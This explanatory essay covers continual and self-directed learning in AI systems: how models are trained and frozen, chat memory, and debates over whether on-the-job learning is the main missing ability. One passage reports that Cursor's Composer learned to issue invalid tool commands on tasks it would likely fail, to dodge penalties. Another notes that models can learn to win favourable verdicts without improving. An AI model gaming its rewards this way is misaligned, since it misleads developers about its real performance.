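# Continuous self-directed learning in AI systems: choosing what to learn, and whether it makes them more capable

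## How AI systems learn now, and what it would mean for them to choose

Continuous self-directed learning means that an AI system keeps learning after its release and chooses what to learn. Current systems do little of this. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude acquire nearly all their abilities before release, from material that people select, and a released model stays the same until its developer releases a new one. Researchers disagree about whether continuous self-directed learning is the main ability these systems still lack, whether existing methods can provide it, and whether the field needs an entirely different kind of learner.

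### Training in stages

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random and change during training. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual training process, in which pretraining on large collections of text produces a base model and post-training then adapts it to practical tasks.

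During pretraining the network works through a passage and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The training program looks up the token that really follows and shifts the weights slightly so that this token becomes more probable. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the aim is to make

$$\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

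as large as possible on average over the whole collection, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The formula has no term for facts, grammar or arithmetic. The model picks those up because they help with prediction.

A base model has wide knowledge but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Post-training deals with this, beginning with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, in this case requests paired with good answers. The formula is the same except that only the tokens of the answer count. Developers often follow this with preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes rewarded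 behaviour more likely.

Few developers publish their whole training schedule. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives it for a model with 32 billion weights. Training on the first 5.5 trillion tokens took about 45 days, on 512 GPUs (the processors used for training) and then on 1,024. Training on another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, took a day and a half. A stage on long documents took a day, and post-training took nine. The whole process took 56 days and cost about $2.75 million. People chose the material throughout. The team drew its pretraining mix from a pool of 9 trillion tokens, repeated the better documents, and tested candidate mixes for the later stages before settling on one.

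Newer models follow the same pattern. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes nearly identical stages, starting with training on 7.1 trillion tokens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial model released in September, gives far less detail but describes the same order, pretraining and then post-training. The model's knowledge stops at June 2026.

### Why the weights then stay fixed

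After training, the developer freezes the model's weights and deploys it for people to use. One reason for freezing them is safety testing. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and points out that a safety test stays valid only as long as the deployed model is the one that was tested. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that stores its lessons outside the model, attributes the prevalence of frozen models to the cost and complexity of constant updates. Learning from users also carries risks. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, if every reaction in a chat changed the weights, malicious users could easily train a model to be racist, and well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training.

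When a chatbot remembers its user's job or dietary habits, it is in most cases reading stored text. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains how ChatGPT does this. In April 2024 ChatGPT became able to save short notes, which it did mostly when the user asked. A year later OpenAI added a background process, "dreaming", that goes through past chats and writes memories without a request. The 2026 version also revises them, so that a note about an upcoming July trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past trip once the month is over. Claude saves its memories as a list of topics, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* shows users how to open, edit or delete each one.

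*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how products of this kind place the user's profile in the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time, at the start of every conversation. The network processes the profile like any other text, such as a letter the user has pasted in. Forgetting something therefore doesn't require changing the network's weights. OpenAI tells users who want ChatGPT to forget something to remove it from the memory summary, saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps.

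Chats can also affect a model's weights more slowly. If the user has left the relevant setting on, OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models, and the effect appears in a later model. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, the blogger nathom considers a developer that uses successful coding sessions to train a new model every month. nathom grants that this might produce very strong coding agents but says it is not continual learning. The distinction seems right to me for a single workplace, because the copy of the model in use there does not improve, and the developer may or may not include what happened there in the data for the next model.

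### Five places for a lesson

Continual learning, in the broad sense, is any change during deployment that outlasts the session in which it arose, whether it is stored in the model's weights or elsewhere. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to the weights and regards chat memory as looking things up. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position, that an agent can absorb feedback and revise its strategies through memory alone, without changing the underlying model. The broad sense is the useful one for predicting whether a mistake will recur. The narrow sense matters for safety because nobody knows a reliable way to remove one bad lesson from the weights, whereas a person can delete a bad note from memory.

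Much of the discussion concerns agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent has five parts that can change.

The obvious way for an AI system to learn is by changing its weights. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, retrains its coding model Composer on its customers' behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it.

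A lesson can also stay in the context window. An agent that has spent all day on one program still has its failed attempts in the window and can avoid repeating them. This is called in-context learning, where the system improves by using material in the window while its weights stay the same. It is a borderline case because the window normally empties when the session ends, so the lesson lasts only if the session stays open or a summary is passed to the next one.

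A memory store holds notes, past episodes or skill files outside the model until a task needs them. In *Memento-Skills*, the agent fetches a relevant skill file, acts on it, and rewrites the file based on the result.

The remaining two, the scaffold and the tools, are easier to overlook. The scaffold is the program that calls the model, supplies its context and connects its tools. If an agent edits its scaffold so that a second calculation checks every total, it changes its future behaviour without writing a note or updating its weights. It can also extend its tools, for instance by writing a converter for foreign date formats and keeping it for later jobs.

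### Who decides what to learn

A system can keep learning without deciding what it learns, though people often confuse the two. Composer changes several times a day, but staff at Cursor decide which user reactions count, how to turn them into rewards, and which tests a new version has to pass. These decisions affect what Composer learns. At first the developers threw out every case where the model had issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty until the developers began to count those cases as failures.

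Conversely, a model could write its own practice problems in the developer's laboratory and then go into use with frozen weights. Self-directed learning is any training or continual learning in which the system itself chooses what to learn, practise or keep.

Chat memory already involves some choice about what to learn. Users can choose by typing "remember this", but ChatGPT also has a background process that sifts old conversations and chooses for itself, within limits the company has set. Anthropic, for example, bars Claude from saving government ID numbers or criminal history even on request, and from saving health or religious information unless the user opts in. This is still far from human-level learning as described by Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning. Liu told Transformer that a system with that ability would have to gather its own training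 data from arbitrary new experience and work out for itself what problem it was solving. Existing methods, Liu said, still depend on people to feed them neatly packaged data.

For example, an agent enters invoices into a company's accounts, and one supplier's form has the labels for the invoice number and purchase-order number swapped. The agent copies both numbers as labelled, so the payment fails to match and a clerk corrects the entry. At least five decisions follow, each of which could be made by either people or the system.

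- What to notice. The correction is one event among several hundred invoices, and it could be the clerk's own slip. Somebody has to suspect a pattern.
- What to practise. The agent could go back over the supplier's earlier invoices to test the suspicion, or rehearse on made-up forms with other fields reversed. It could also do nothing and wait for the next one.
- What to keep. The candidates run from the one corrected entry, through a rule about this supplier, to a general habit of checking a number's format before trusting its label. The general habit would help most often and could also do the most harm if it were wrong.
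- Where to store it. A note, a line in the scaffold, a checking tool and a change to the weights would all serve, and they differ in cost and in how easily someone can undo them.
- When to discard it. If the supplier repairs the form in March, the rule starts to cause the error it once prevented.

A system that keeps a lesson also has to record where it applies. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how, in agents that repair programs, a rule learned from one kind of bug can end up in prompts about another kind through a shared memory. In the invoice example, a note to swap the two numbers without naming the supplier would correct that supplier's account but introduce errors into the others.

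The highest-level choice is which rules the system learns by. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates an inner loop, which updates stored knowledge, from an outer loop, which adjusts the policy for managing that knowledge based on how well the agent performs. An agent that controlled its own outer loop would choose how it makes decisions about its stored knowledge. People mostly lack this kind of control, since a student can choose the subject and the exercises but can't redesign how the brain forms memories.

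### Tuesday's invoice

On Tuesday the same supplier sends another invoice. A frozen model with no notes will most likely repeat Monday's mistake, and keep repeating it for as long as the company uses that model. It may well have handled the supplier's other invoices correctly on Monday afternoon, while the correction was still in its context window, but it no longer has that correction. The clerk can stop the errors by adding a warning to the agent's standing instructions, but in that case the clerk, rather than the model, has learned from the mistake.

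A model with notes gets the invoice right if Monday's note exists, the search finds it, and the model applies it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) measured how much such notes can help. Its agents had frozen weights and an external memory, which they filled from verdicts on their work and later corrections. With the model Mistral Large, the success rate on a single try was 2.6 times that of a baseline that looked things up in a fixed collection of documents, and 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks became solvable. So notes can carry useful lessons, though most of the unsolved tasks stayed unsolved. Because the agents were told from outside whether they had succeeded, the result is better evidence about keeping and using lessons than about noticing them.

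A model that updates its weights would train overnight on the corrected entry and, if all went well, read Tuesday's form correctly without having to find a note. It might also handle forms from another supplier whose software makes the same error. But one correction is very little to train on. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's training signal is noisy and that progress takes large batches. For the model to learn from a single example, training has to change the weights a lot, which damages its other abilities.

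That damage is called catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities when new training overwrites the weights that supported them. The same weights help a network read invoices, write French and add up columns of numbers. A basic training step replaces the weights $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$, where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new examples, the gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The formula has no term for old abilities, so a step can ruin them without the damage showing up in $L_{\text{new}}$. Researchers first saw this effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. It also occurs in large language models, although developers can limit it, for instance by mixing old training material with the new.

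People forget too, but learning to park does not make them forget how to steer. The usual explanation, which Transformer summarises, is that the brain divides the work. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, so a new memory leaves old ones mostly intact. The neocortex changes slowly and builds up general knowledge over many repetitions, much as a network's weights do in training. Transformer concludes that language models have nothing equivalent to the hippocampus. This is a little too strong, since a memory store also records single events quickly and keeps them separate. *Real AGI*, a short post that proposes a definition of general intelligence, counts four kinds of continuous learning in people and credits language-model agents with "one and a fraction". But the hippocampus also helps train the neocortex, by recalling the same experience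 repeatedly until it becomes general knowledge. An invoice agent with a notebook normally has no such process, so it still has to look up the note on its hundredth invoice from the supplier.

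## The view that learning on the job is the main missing ability

Seth Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that AI agents need to learn on the job. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can handle as wide a range of intellectual work as a person.) He compares agents that can't do this to people with dense anterograde amnesia, who keep old knowledge and skills but can't form new memories of events. An invoice agent that still has to look up its note on the hundredth invoice is in roughly that position. Herd, who has studied how the brain performs complex thinking for more than two decades, wrote the post mainly to warn that memory can alter an agent's aims. The warning depends on his claim that agents that learn at work will have a large economic advantage over agents that don't.

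### The worker without new memories

Herd imagines giving a person without memory an office job. They could do simple tasks by following written instructions, much as an agent follows a prompt. But even data entry has common errors and odd cases, which an ordinary employee learns to recognise. A short hint from a colleague, such as a warning that two fields are easy to reverse, helps a lot. For the worker without memory, somebody has to add every hint to the instructions, which get longer and still miss cases. Herd reports hearing that supervising agents this way is as maddening as supervising such a worker would be.

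Forgetting also wastes work. Newer models often solve a problem through a long chain of reasoning, which takes time and money. If the model forgets the solution, its user pays for the same reasoning again, and the second attempt may fail. Forgetting also makes long projects harder, because people organise them by remembering which parts they have finished. METR, which evaluates AI models, had found that the length of the tasks agents could complete was growing exponentially. Herd suggested that METR's tasks might happen to need little memory, in which case the trend would be weaker evidence about real projects.

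The comparison slightly understates what the patients can learn. In a draft shared in the comments on his earlier post *Real AGI*, Herd notes that people with this amnesia can still use new knowledge if they encounter it often enough. A model with frozen weights lacks this slow kind of learning, but its context window holds far more than a person can keep in mind.

### Four kinds of learning, and why agents did not use them

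*Real AGI* matches each of its four kinds of human learning to something that developers could build into an agent.

- Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. Its counterpart is the context window. Herd thinks both have the same weakness, which is that a good deal fits in but only part of it comes out usefully.
- Episodic memory, the quick record of single events, has a rough counterpart in stores that index text by its meaning and fetch the passages closest to the present situation.
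- Semantic memory (general knowledge) and habit correspond to training the weights on the agent's own experience.
- Reinforcement learning in the brain uses dopamine to strengthen whatever led to reward. An agent could do something similar during deployment, with scores from its users or from another model.

Herd argued in 2025 that the parts for such a system already existed. He thought developers could manage the context window, retrieve stored episodes or fine-tune the weights without a breakthrough in any of these methods. He admitted that retrieval often misses the most relevant memory and that fine-tuning can damage a model, but he thought researchers had promising remedies for both. He was optimistic because a language model already represents the meaning of a passage in great detail, including what the passage is relevant to, which makes it easier to find the right memory.

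One reader of *Real AGI* objected that connecting the parts would be harder than Herd supposed, because a system would have to learn the connections instead of having engineers write them. Herd agreed that the two large projects of this kind he had worked on had been a nightmare. But he expected language models to make the work easier, since a component with general intelligence can help control the others.

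Herd asked why agents in 2025 did not already use memory as people do. After looking through the projects he could find, he concluded that the agents were not competent enough to direct their own memory. Their creators chose what they learned, task by task, and the agents remained poor at anything new. If he is right, self-directed learning should appear as agents get better at everything else, without a separate invention.

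### Why Patel could not coach a model

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, reached a similar view by trying to use models as staff. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending more than a hundred hours on small tools for producing the show. He wanted models to make automatic transcripts readable, find clips worth posting and help write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. A new employee might start at the same level and then improve, but Patel had no way to make the model better at the job.

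Patel could rewrite the model's instructions, but he compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He could also correct the model as they worked. When they wrote an essay together, its first few paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions became good after he replaced those paragraphs with his own. By the end of the session, the model had lost what it had learned about his taste. A summary passed to the next session would save some of it, but Patel had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

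The remaining option was to train the model on Patel's work. His editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, without anyone designing exercises for each part of their job. Patel could imagine a model that took a general comment, wrote its own practice problems and trained on them, which would be fully self-directed learning. But he thought this sounded really hard and doubted it would work for many kinds of task.

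The saxophone example favours Patel's case because playing an instrument is a physical skill that is hard to convey in text. Editing a transcript is closer to something a style guide can teach, and the agents in *Learning on the Job* did solve more tasks with notes. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to the essay that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's particular tasks, and that companies just hadn't turned it into an easy-to-use feature (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025).

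Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recalls a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees, but argues that the training would be specific to how one laboratory prepares its slides. The biologist also has many other small tasks, which differ from her colleagues' and change from day to day. Building training for each task would cost more than it saved, so a useful worker has to learn them from a comment or from experience.

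This may also explain why programming advanced faster than other work. Patel argued in a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a codebase acts as a memory outside the model because it already contains much of what a new programmer needs to know. Patel didn't know how many other jobs had anything comparable. By then he rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for choosing clips, but he still hired people to do it. His informal rating had risen because the models were better, not because he had coached them.

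### What many copies could learn together

Models that could learn on the job would have an advantage that no human employee has, because a company can run many copies of one model. Patel expects the copies to combine what they learn, so that a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. In June 2025 he thought such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly, even if nobody improved its algorithms further. The December essay describes how this might work, using an idea from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do jobs and return what they had learned to a central model, which would train on it in batches.

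In his reply, Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime. He expected AI training runs to reach about 10²⁷, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. A system that learned as much from each operation as a person does would therefore be far beyond human ability as soon as its training finished. He concludes more cautiously that learning as much as a person does from each example may take much more computation than the brain uses, which would make the jump in ability slower.

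By December Patel had also become more cautious about runaway gains. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, he wrote, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. He guessed that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies. One simple version is

$$E(n) = E(1)\, n^{-\alpha}$$

where $E(n)$ is the error that remains when $n$ copies have pooled their experience and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, a value chosen here only for illustration, ten times as many copies would reduce the error by about a fifth, whether the number rose from 10 to 100 or from 100,000 to a million. Patel also expected rival companies to copy any breakthrough quickly, so he did not think the first one to make progress would stay ahead for long.

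### Experience that goes unused

The benefits of pooling agents' experience should appear first in AI research. People become better researchers over years of reading papers, writing code and watching projects fail. Agents now do much of the same work, and together they gather research experience far faster than any person. Yet that experience has not made them as good as an experienced human at taking a project from first idea to finished paper.

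One explanation is that people learn more from each result than agents do. After a failed experiment, a good researcher asks whether they expected the failure and which early sign they missed, and chooses the next project differently as a result. Telling an agent to record its predictions and keep a research log helps somewhat, but no one has a reliable way to make agents identify the important lesson and apply it without a reminder. An agent's notes also usually stay with one user, so a thousand copies can each try the same failed approach.

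The argument shows that agents waste a lot of experience, but not that this waste is the main reason they fall short. They might choose poor projects because they judge ideas badly, and keeping a perfect record of their bad judgments would not fix that. Agents have also become better at research without learning on the job. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Most of that rise probably came from newly trained models, since agents that learn on the job and keep the lessons are still rare.

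### How soon

Herd and Patel both expected the ability to arrive in stages, but they differed about the pace. In the comments on *Real AGI* in 2024, Herd called five years "well within my timeline" for a system with all the abilities in his definition, including continuous learning, but said it could take longer. In his 2025 post, he expected memory to improve alongside agents' other abilities.

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand the show as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to current models, but seven years seemed long enough to find one, since the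 first GPT model had appeared only seven years earlier. In the December essay, he predicted that some laboratory would release a partial version of continuous learning in 2026 and that human-level learning might take five to ten years, or until 2030 to 2035.

Others in the field agreed with the diagnosis more than with the dates. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also considered continual learning a major bottleneck. Amodei said it might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028. In his reply to Patel's first essay, on the same Dwarkesh Podcast page, he argues that once AI systems write code better than any person, they will speed up AI research so much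 that an invention that seems due in 2032 will arrive within months.

Patel rejected this reasoning in December 2025. He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build that ability, after human researchers had failed for most of a century. Eleven months later he changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he writes that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. AI's sudden success in mathematics persuaded him, because AI research also has many problems where a computer can check whether an idea works. The new forecast presumably covers video editing, so it replaces his even bet on 2032.

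In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. GPT-6, he says, can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. However, he now thinks that AI systems can become excellent researchers first and bring about the missing abilities afterwards, so the lack of on-the-job learning need not delay progress for long. Kokotajlo has also moved his date forward. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while the other guest in that debate, Ege Erdil, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

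The contrast between the prizes and the video editor casts some doubt on Herd's diagnosis. Agents have become far more competent since early 2025, and some now choose what to remember, as ChatGPT does when it goes through old chats. If a lack of general competence had been the only obstacle, agents should have improved as much at learning a job as at proving theorems, and according to Patel they haven't. Agents may have to learn to direct their own memory as a separate skill.

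### The argument in seven premises

Herd and Patel emphasize different points, and neither sets out the argument as a list. The seven premises below are a rough reconstruction of the argument they share. The first three give the diagnosis, and the other four describe what a remedy would need.

1. Most skilled jobs depend on knowledge that workers pick up in the job, and developers can't supply all of it beforehand.
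2. Current models don't keep such knowledge well enough. The context window empties, and notes and summaries leave out too much.
3. This limits the use of AI in whole jobs more than weak reasoning or poor handling of tools does.
4. A system can come to recognise which experiences contain a lesson, without a person pointing them out.
5. Study and practice that the system chooses for itself will add to its abilities.
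6. The weights, a memory store, a long context or some mixture of these can hold the lessons without ruining what the system could do before.
7. The resulting work will be worth more than the learning costs.

If all seven hold, learning on the job is the main missing ability and developers have good reason to build it. Pooling would multiply the gains, but it isn't essential, because a single agent that learned one job well would already meet the need that Patel describes.

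Greenblatt accepts that learning on the job is very useful but disputes the third premise. In mid-2025, he wrote, agents working alone on software couldn't match people who had three hours for the same task, usually because the agents were confused or managed the work badly. People can learn little about a job in three hours, so something other than an inability to learn on the job must have limited the agents.

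He also thinks that the fourth and fifth premises describe a difference of degree. He says people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning does the same less efficiently. AI systems need many more examples for each improvement. They are also worse at judging their own work, especially once training rewards them for favourable verdicts, because they can then learn to get those verdicts without doing the job better. Greenblatt saw steady progress on both problems.

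## The view that long context, notes and regular retraining are enough

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in a 2025 reply to Patel on his blog Interconnects that continual learning, as Patel describes it, is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thinks the fault lies in the tools around the models. He knew of nobody who had gathered everything relevant to their own job and put it in a form that a model could easily read, so models were working with a small part of what an employee knows. If the tools supplied the rest, Lambert argues, models of the existing kind would appear to learn on the job. They would do it differently from people, but he doesn't see that as a problem, and compares it to aircraft designers no longer copying birds.

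### Missing context

Lambert's example is his own blog. He used GPT-5 Pro to estimate that his posts totalled about 500,000 tokens, and the Claude and Gemini models of the time could take in a million or more. He had never tried loading them all, but he was confident that a system given every post, labelled by topic and by how well it had done, could make useful suggestions about formatting the next one. For harder work, he wanted a system that searches all of a person's recent work before it answers. He expected better context management in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

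The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers Patel's complaints one at a time in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). If a model writes well only after Patel has rewritten four paragraphs, he can start every session with a collection of such rewrites. If Claude Code undoes an improvement because a summary left out the reason for it, the reason can go in a code comment, which the model can read in the next session. Mowshowitz wasn't sure that this worked yet. He also thinks the saxophone comparison leaves out advantages that a music teacher lacks. A user can give the model millions of tokens of notes, let it write programs to help itself, and restart it from the same state as often as necessary.

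He adds that employers invest far more in people. American doctors spend about twelve years in college, medical school and residency, and many other employees cost their employers more than they bring in for years. Few companies have put comparable effort into one AI worker, partly because a better model is always about to be released.

These remedies still depend on a person to notice what matters. Patel would have to pick the examples, and a programmer would have to know which reason to write down. This is much like supervising Herd's worker who can't form new memories, though one good file can serve thousands of sessions. To learn as an employee does, the model would have to write the notes itself.

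### Notes that outlast the model

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post from early 2026, proposes that long context, notes and regular retraining are enough. By the end of a task, the model may have a dozen novels' worth of information in its context window. Before the session closes, it writes two kinds of text. Short memories, such as a company's preference for German, stay in the context window from then on. The model also saves detailed documentation of what it did and learned to disk, and opens it in later sessions when needed.

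Products already do some of this, without great results. According to the post, this is because such notes are hard to write. The model has to separate what it learned that day, which a fresh copy would not know, from what was already in its weights. It also has to guess how the fresh copy will interpret each note. Reading notes takes skill too. Kimi K2.5, for example, kept working an irrelevant note about apples into its answers.

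The post suggests training both skills with reinforcement learning. The model completes a task and writes its notes, then fresh copies attempt more tasks with those notes available. A simple version of the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=0}^{n} s_i - \lambda m$$

where $s_0$ is the score on the first task, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores on the later ones, $m$ is the length of the memories, and $\lambda$ is a small penalty that discourages the model from writing everything down. As a rough guess, the post would make 89% of the later tasks similar to the first, 10% unrelated and 1% identical. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. Developers would choose the tasks and the scoring, but nobody would have to tell the model which lessons to keep. The idea is still a sketch, and the post reports no experiment.

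To estimate how long notes could accumulate, suppose that the context window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of it (these numbers are invented but plausible). If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space lasts more than a year. By then the developer will probably have released a new model, which inherits the notes and can shorten them because it is more capable. Under this scheme, the system gains information every day but becomes more intelligent only when a new model arrives.

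Herd objected in the comments that many businesses can't let a developer train on their internal work. The reply was that a company can keep its notes private and load them into whichever model it uses next. Customised weights are less portable, because the company would have to repeat the training for every new model. For people who don't need privacy, another commenter, who runs the website Gwern.net, recommends publishing the documentation so that later models learn it in pretraining. The commenter therefore expected Claude Opus 4.6, whose knowledge stopped in May 2025, to know some of the site's essays but not its newer style manual.

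### What Amodei and Douglas predicted

Amodei has defended a similar view since mid-2025. In a Big Technology Podcast interview that July (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), the host read him Patel's complaint. Amodei answered that language models could transform the economy even if nobody ever solved continual learning. He said that ten million Nobel-level biologists who couldn't absorb new information would still make a lot of breakthroughs.

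He also thought the limitation was less severe than that. Models learn within the context window, and he saw no reason in principle why it couldn't hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He said reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until developers used reinforcement learning and let models write down their working. He said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning would turn out the same way, but he didn't describe that evidence.

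In his February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within one or two years. Patel objected that context windows had barely grown for about two years and that models seemed to get worse as they filled up. Amodei blamed engineering problems. A model trained on short contexts may do badly on long ones, and long contexts take up a lot of GPU memory.

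They also disagreed about programming. Patel had called the codebase an unusual external memory. Amodei replied that this supports his case, because a new engineer may need six months to learn a codebase that a model can read. Both can be right, since reading works wherever someone has written the knowledge down. Much of what Patel's video editor needs to know is unwritten, and Amodei expected an AI to collect it by studying past interviews and the history of edits, looking up viewers' reactions and asking the staff questions. That would be self-directed learning without changes to the model's weights. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that within one to three years an AI could match an editor with six months' experience.

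Transformer reported Douglas's bolder forecast of a satisfying solution in 2026. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic's Sholto Douglas on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), in February he was discussing a different kind of progress, in which longer reasoning on hard problems brought the model closer to the standard of a human coworker.

As of early December 2026, Douglas's prediction looks wrong. In May the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* described a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where AI is furthest behind people. In August Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still described it as something to come. On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which still describes models that go through pretraining and then reinforcement learning. A laboratory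 may have something better that it hasn't released. Cursor's frequent retraining and ChatGPT's self-revising memory are partial successes, and ChatGPT's memory fits Lambert's forecast for 2026 quite well. But neither gives a company an AI employee that improves over six months as a person would. Amodei's window for continual learning runs until early 2028.

### Progress without learning on the job

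Meanwhile, models have improved quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score rose from about 137 in September 2024, with OpenAI's first reasoning models, to 154 in November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models not trained to reason step by step.

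Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Much of the rise came from reinforcement learning on tasks that developers supplied. The evidence is a comparison by Kaplan, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5. A third model, o3, scored 149, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Anthropic now has thousands of environments for this kind of training.

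Pretraining has also improved. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

Many people attribute Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025 to programming agents that help develop the next model. In a short November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic merely got the full benefit of reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, at different times. Neither explanation requires a deployed system that chose what to learn.

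Still, outsiders can't tell how much users' sessions contributed. Cursor says it trains on its customers' sessions, and OpenAI says it may. When Amodei was asked in 2025 why Claude was so good at programming, he said that Anthropic doesn't talk about it externally. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The stated purpose was to keep information from rival developers. The removed material may have nothing to do with users' data, but its removal shows how little a developer has to reveal about what drives its progress.

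If sessions did contribute a lot, that would support the case for regular retraining, because the developer would have chosen the sessions and trained a new model on them. So the record is strong evidence that AI can become far more capable without directing its own learning. It is weaker evidence about whole jobs, which can depend on things that vary between workplaces, such as Patel's taste in clips. A benchmark question usually contains everything needed to answer it, and a problem like the Riemann hypothesis is the same everywhere. Lambert limits his claim differently, saying that better context may be enough for a good co-editor but not for new biological research, where models would have to learn the necessary skills from scratch.

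### Last month's transcripts in next month's model

nathom calls monthly retraining "only a bandaid" and explains why with two terms. A system's world model is its general understanding of how things work. Its world state is its record of what has happened so far, which in a language model exists only while the context lasts. Training on last month's successful sessions improves the world model of the next release. People improve their general understanding and can also recall particular events in order, in more detail when they matter more.

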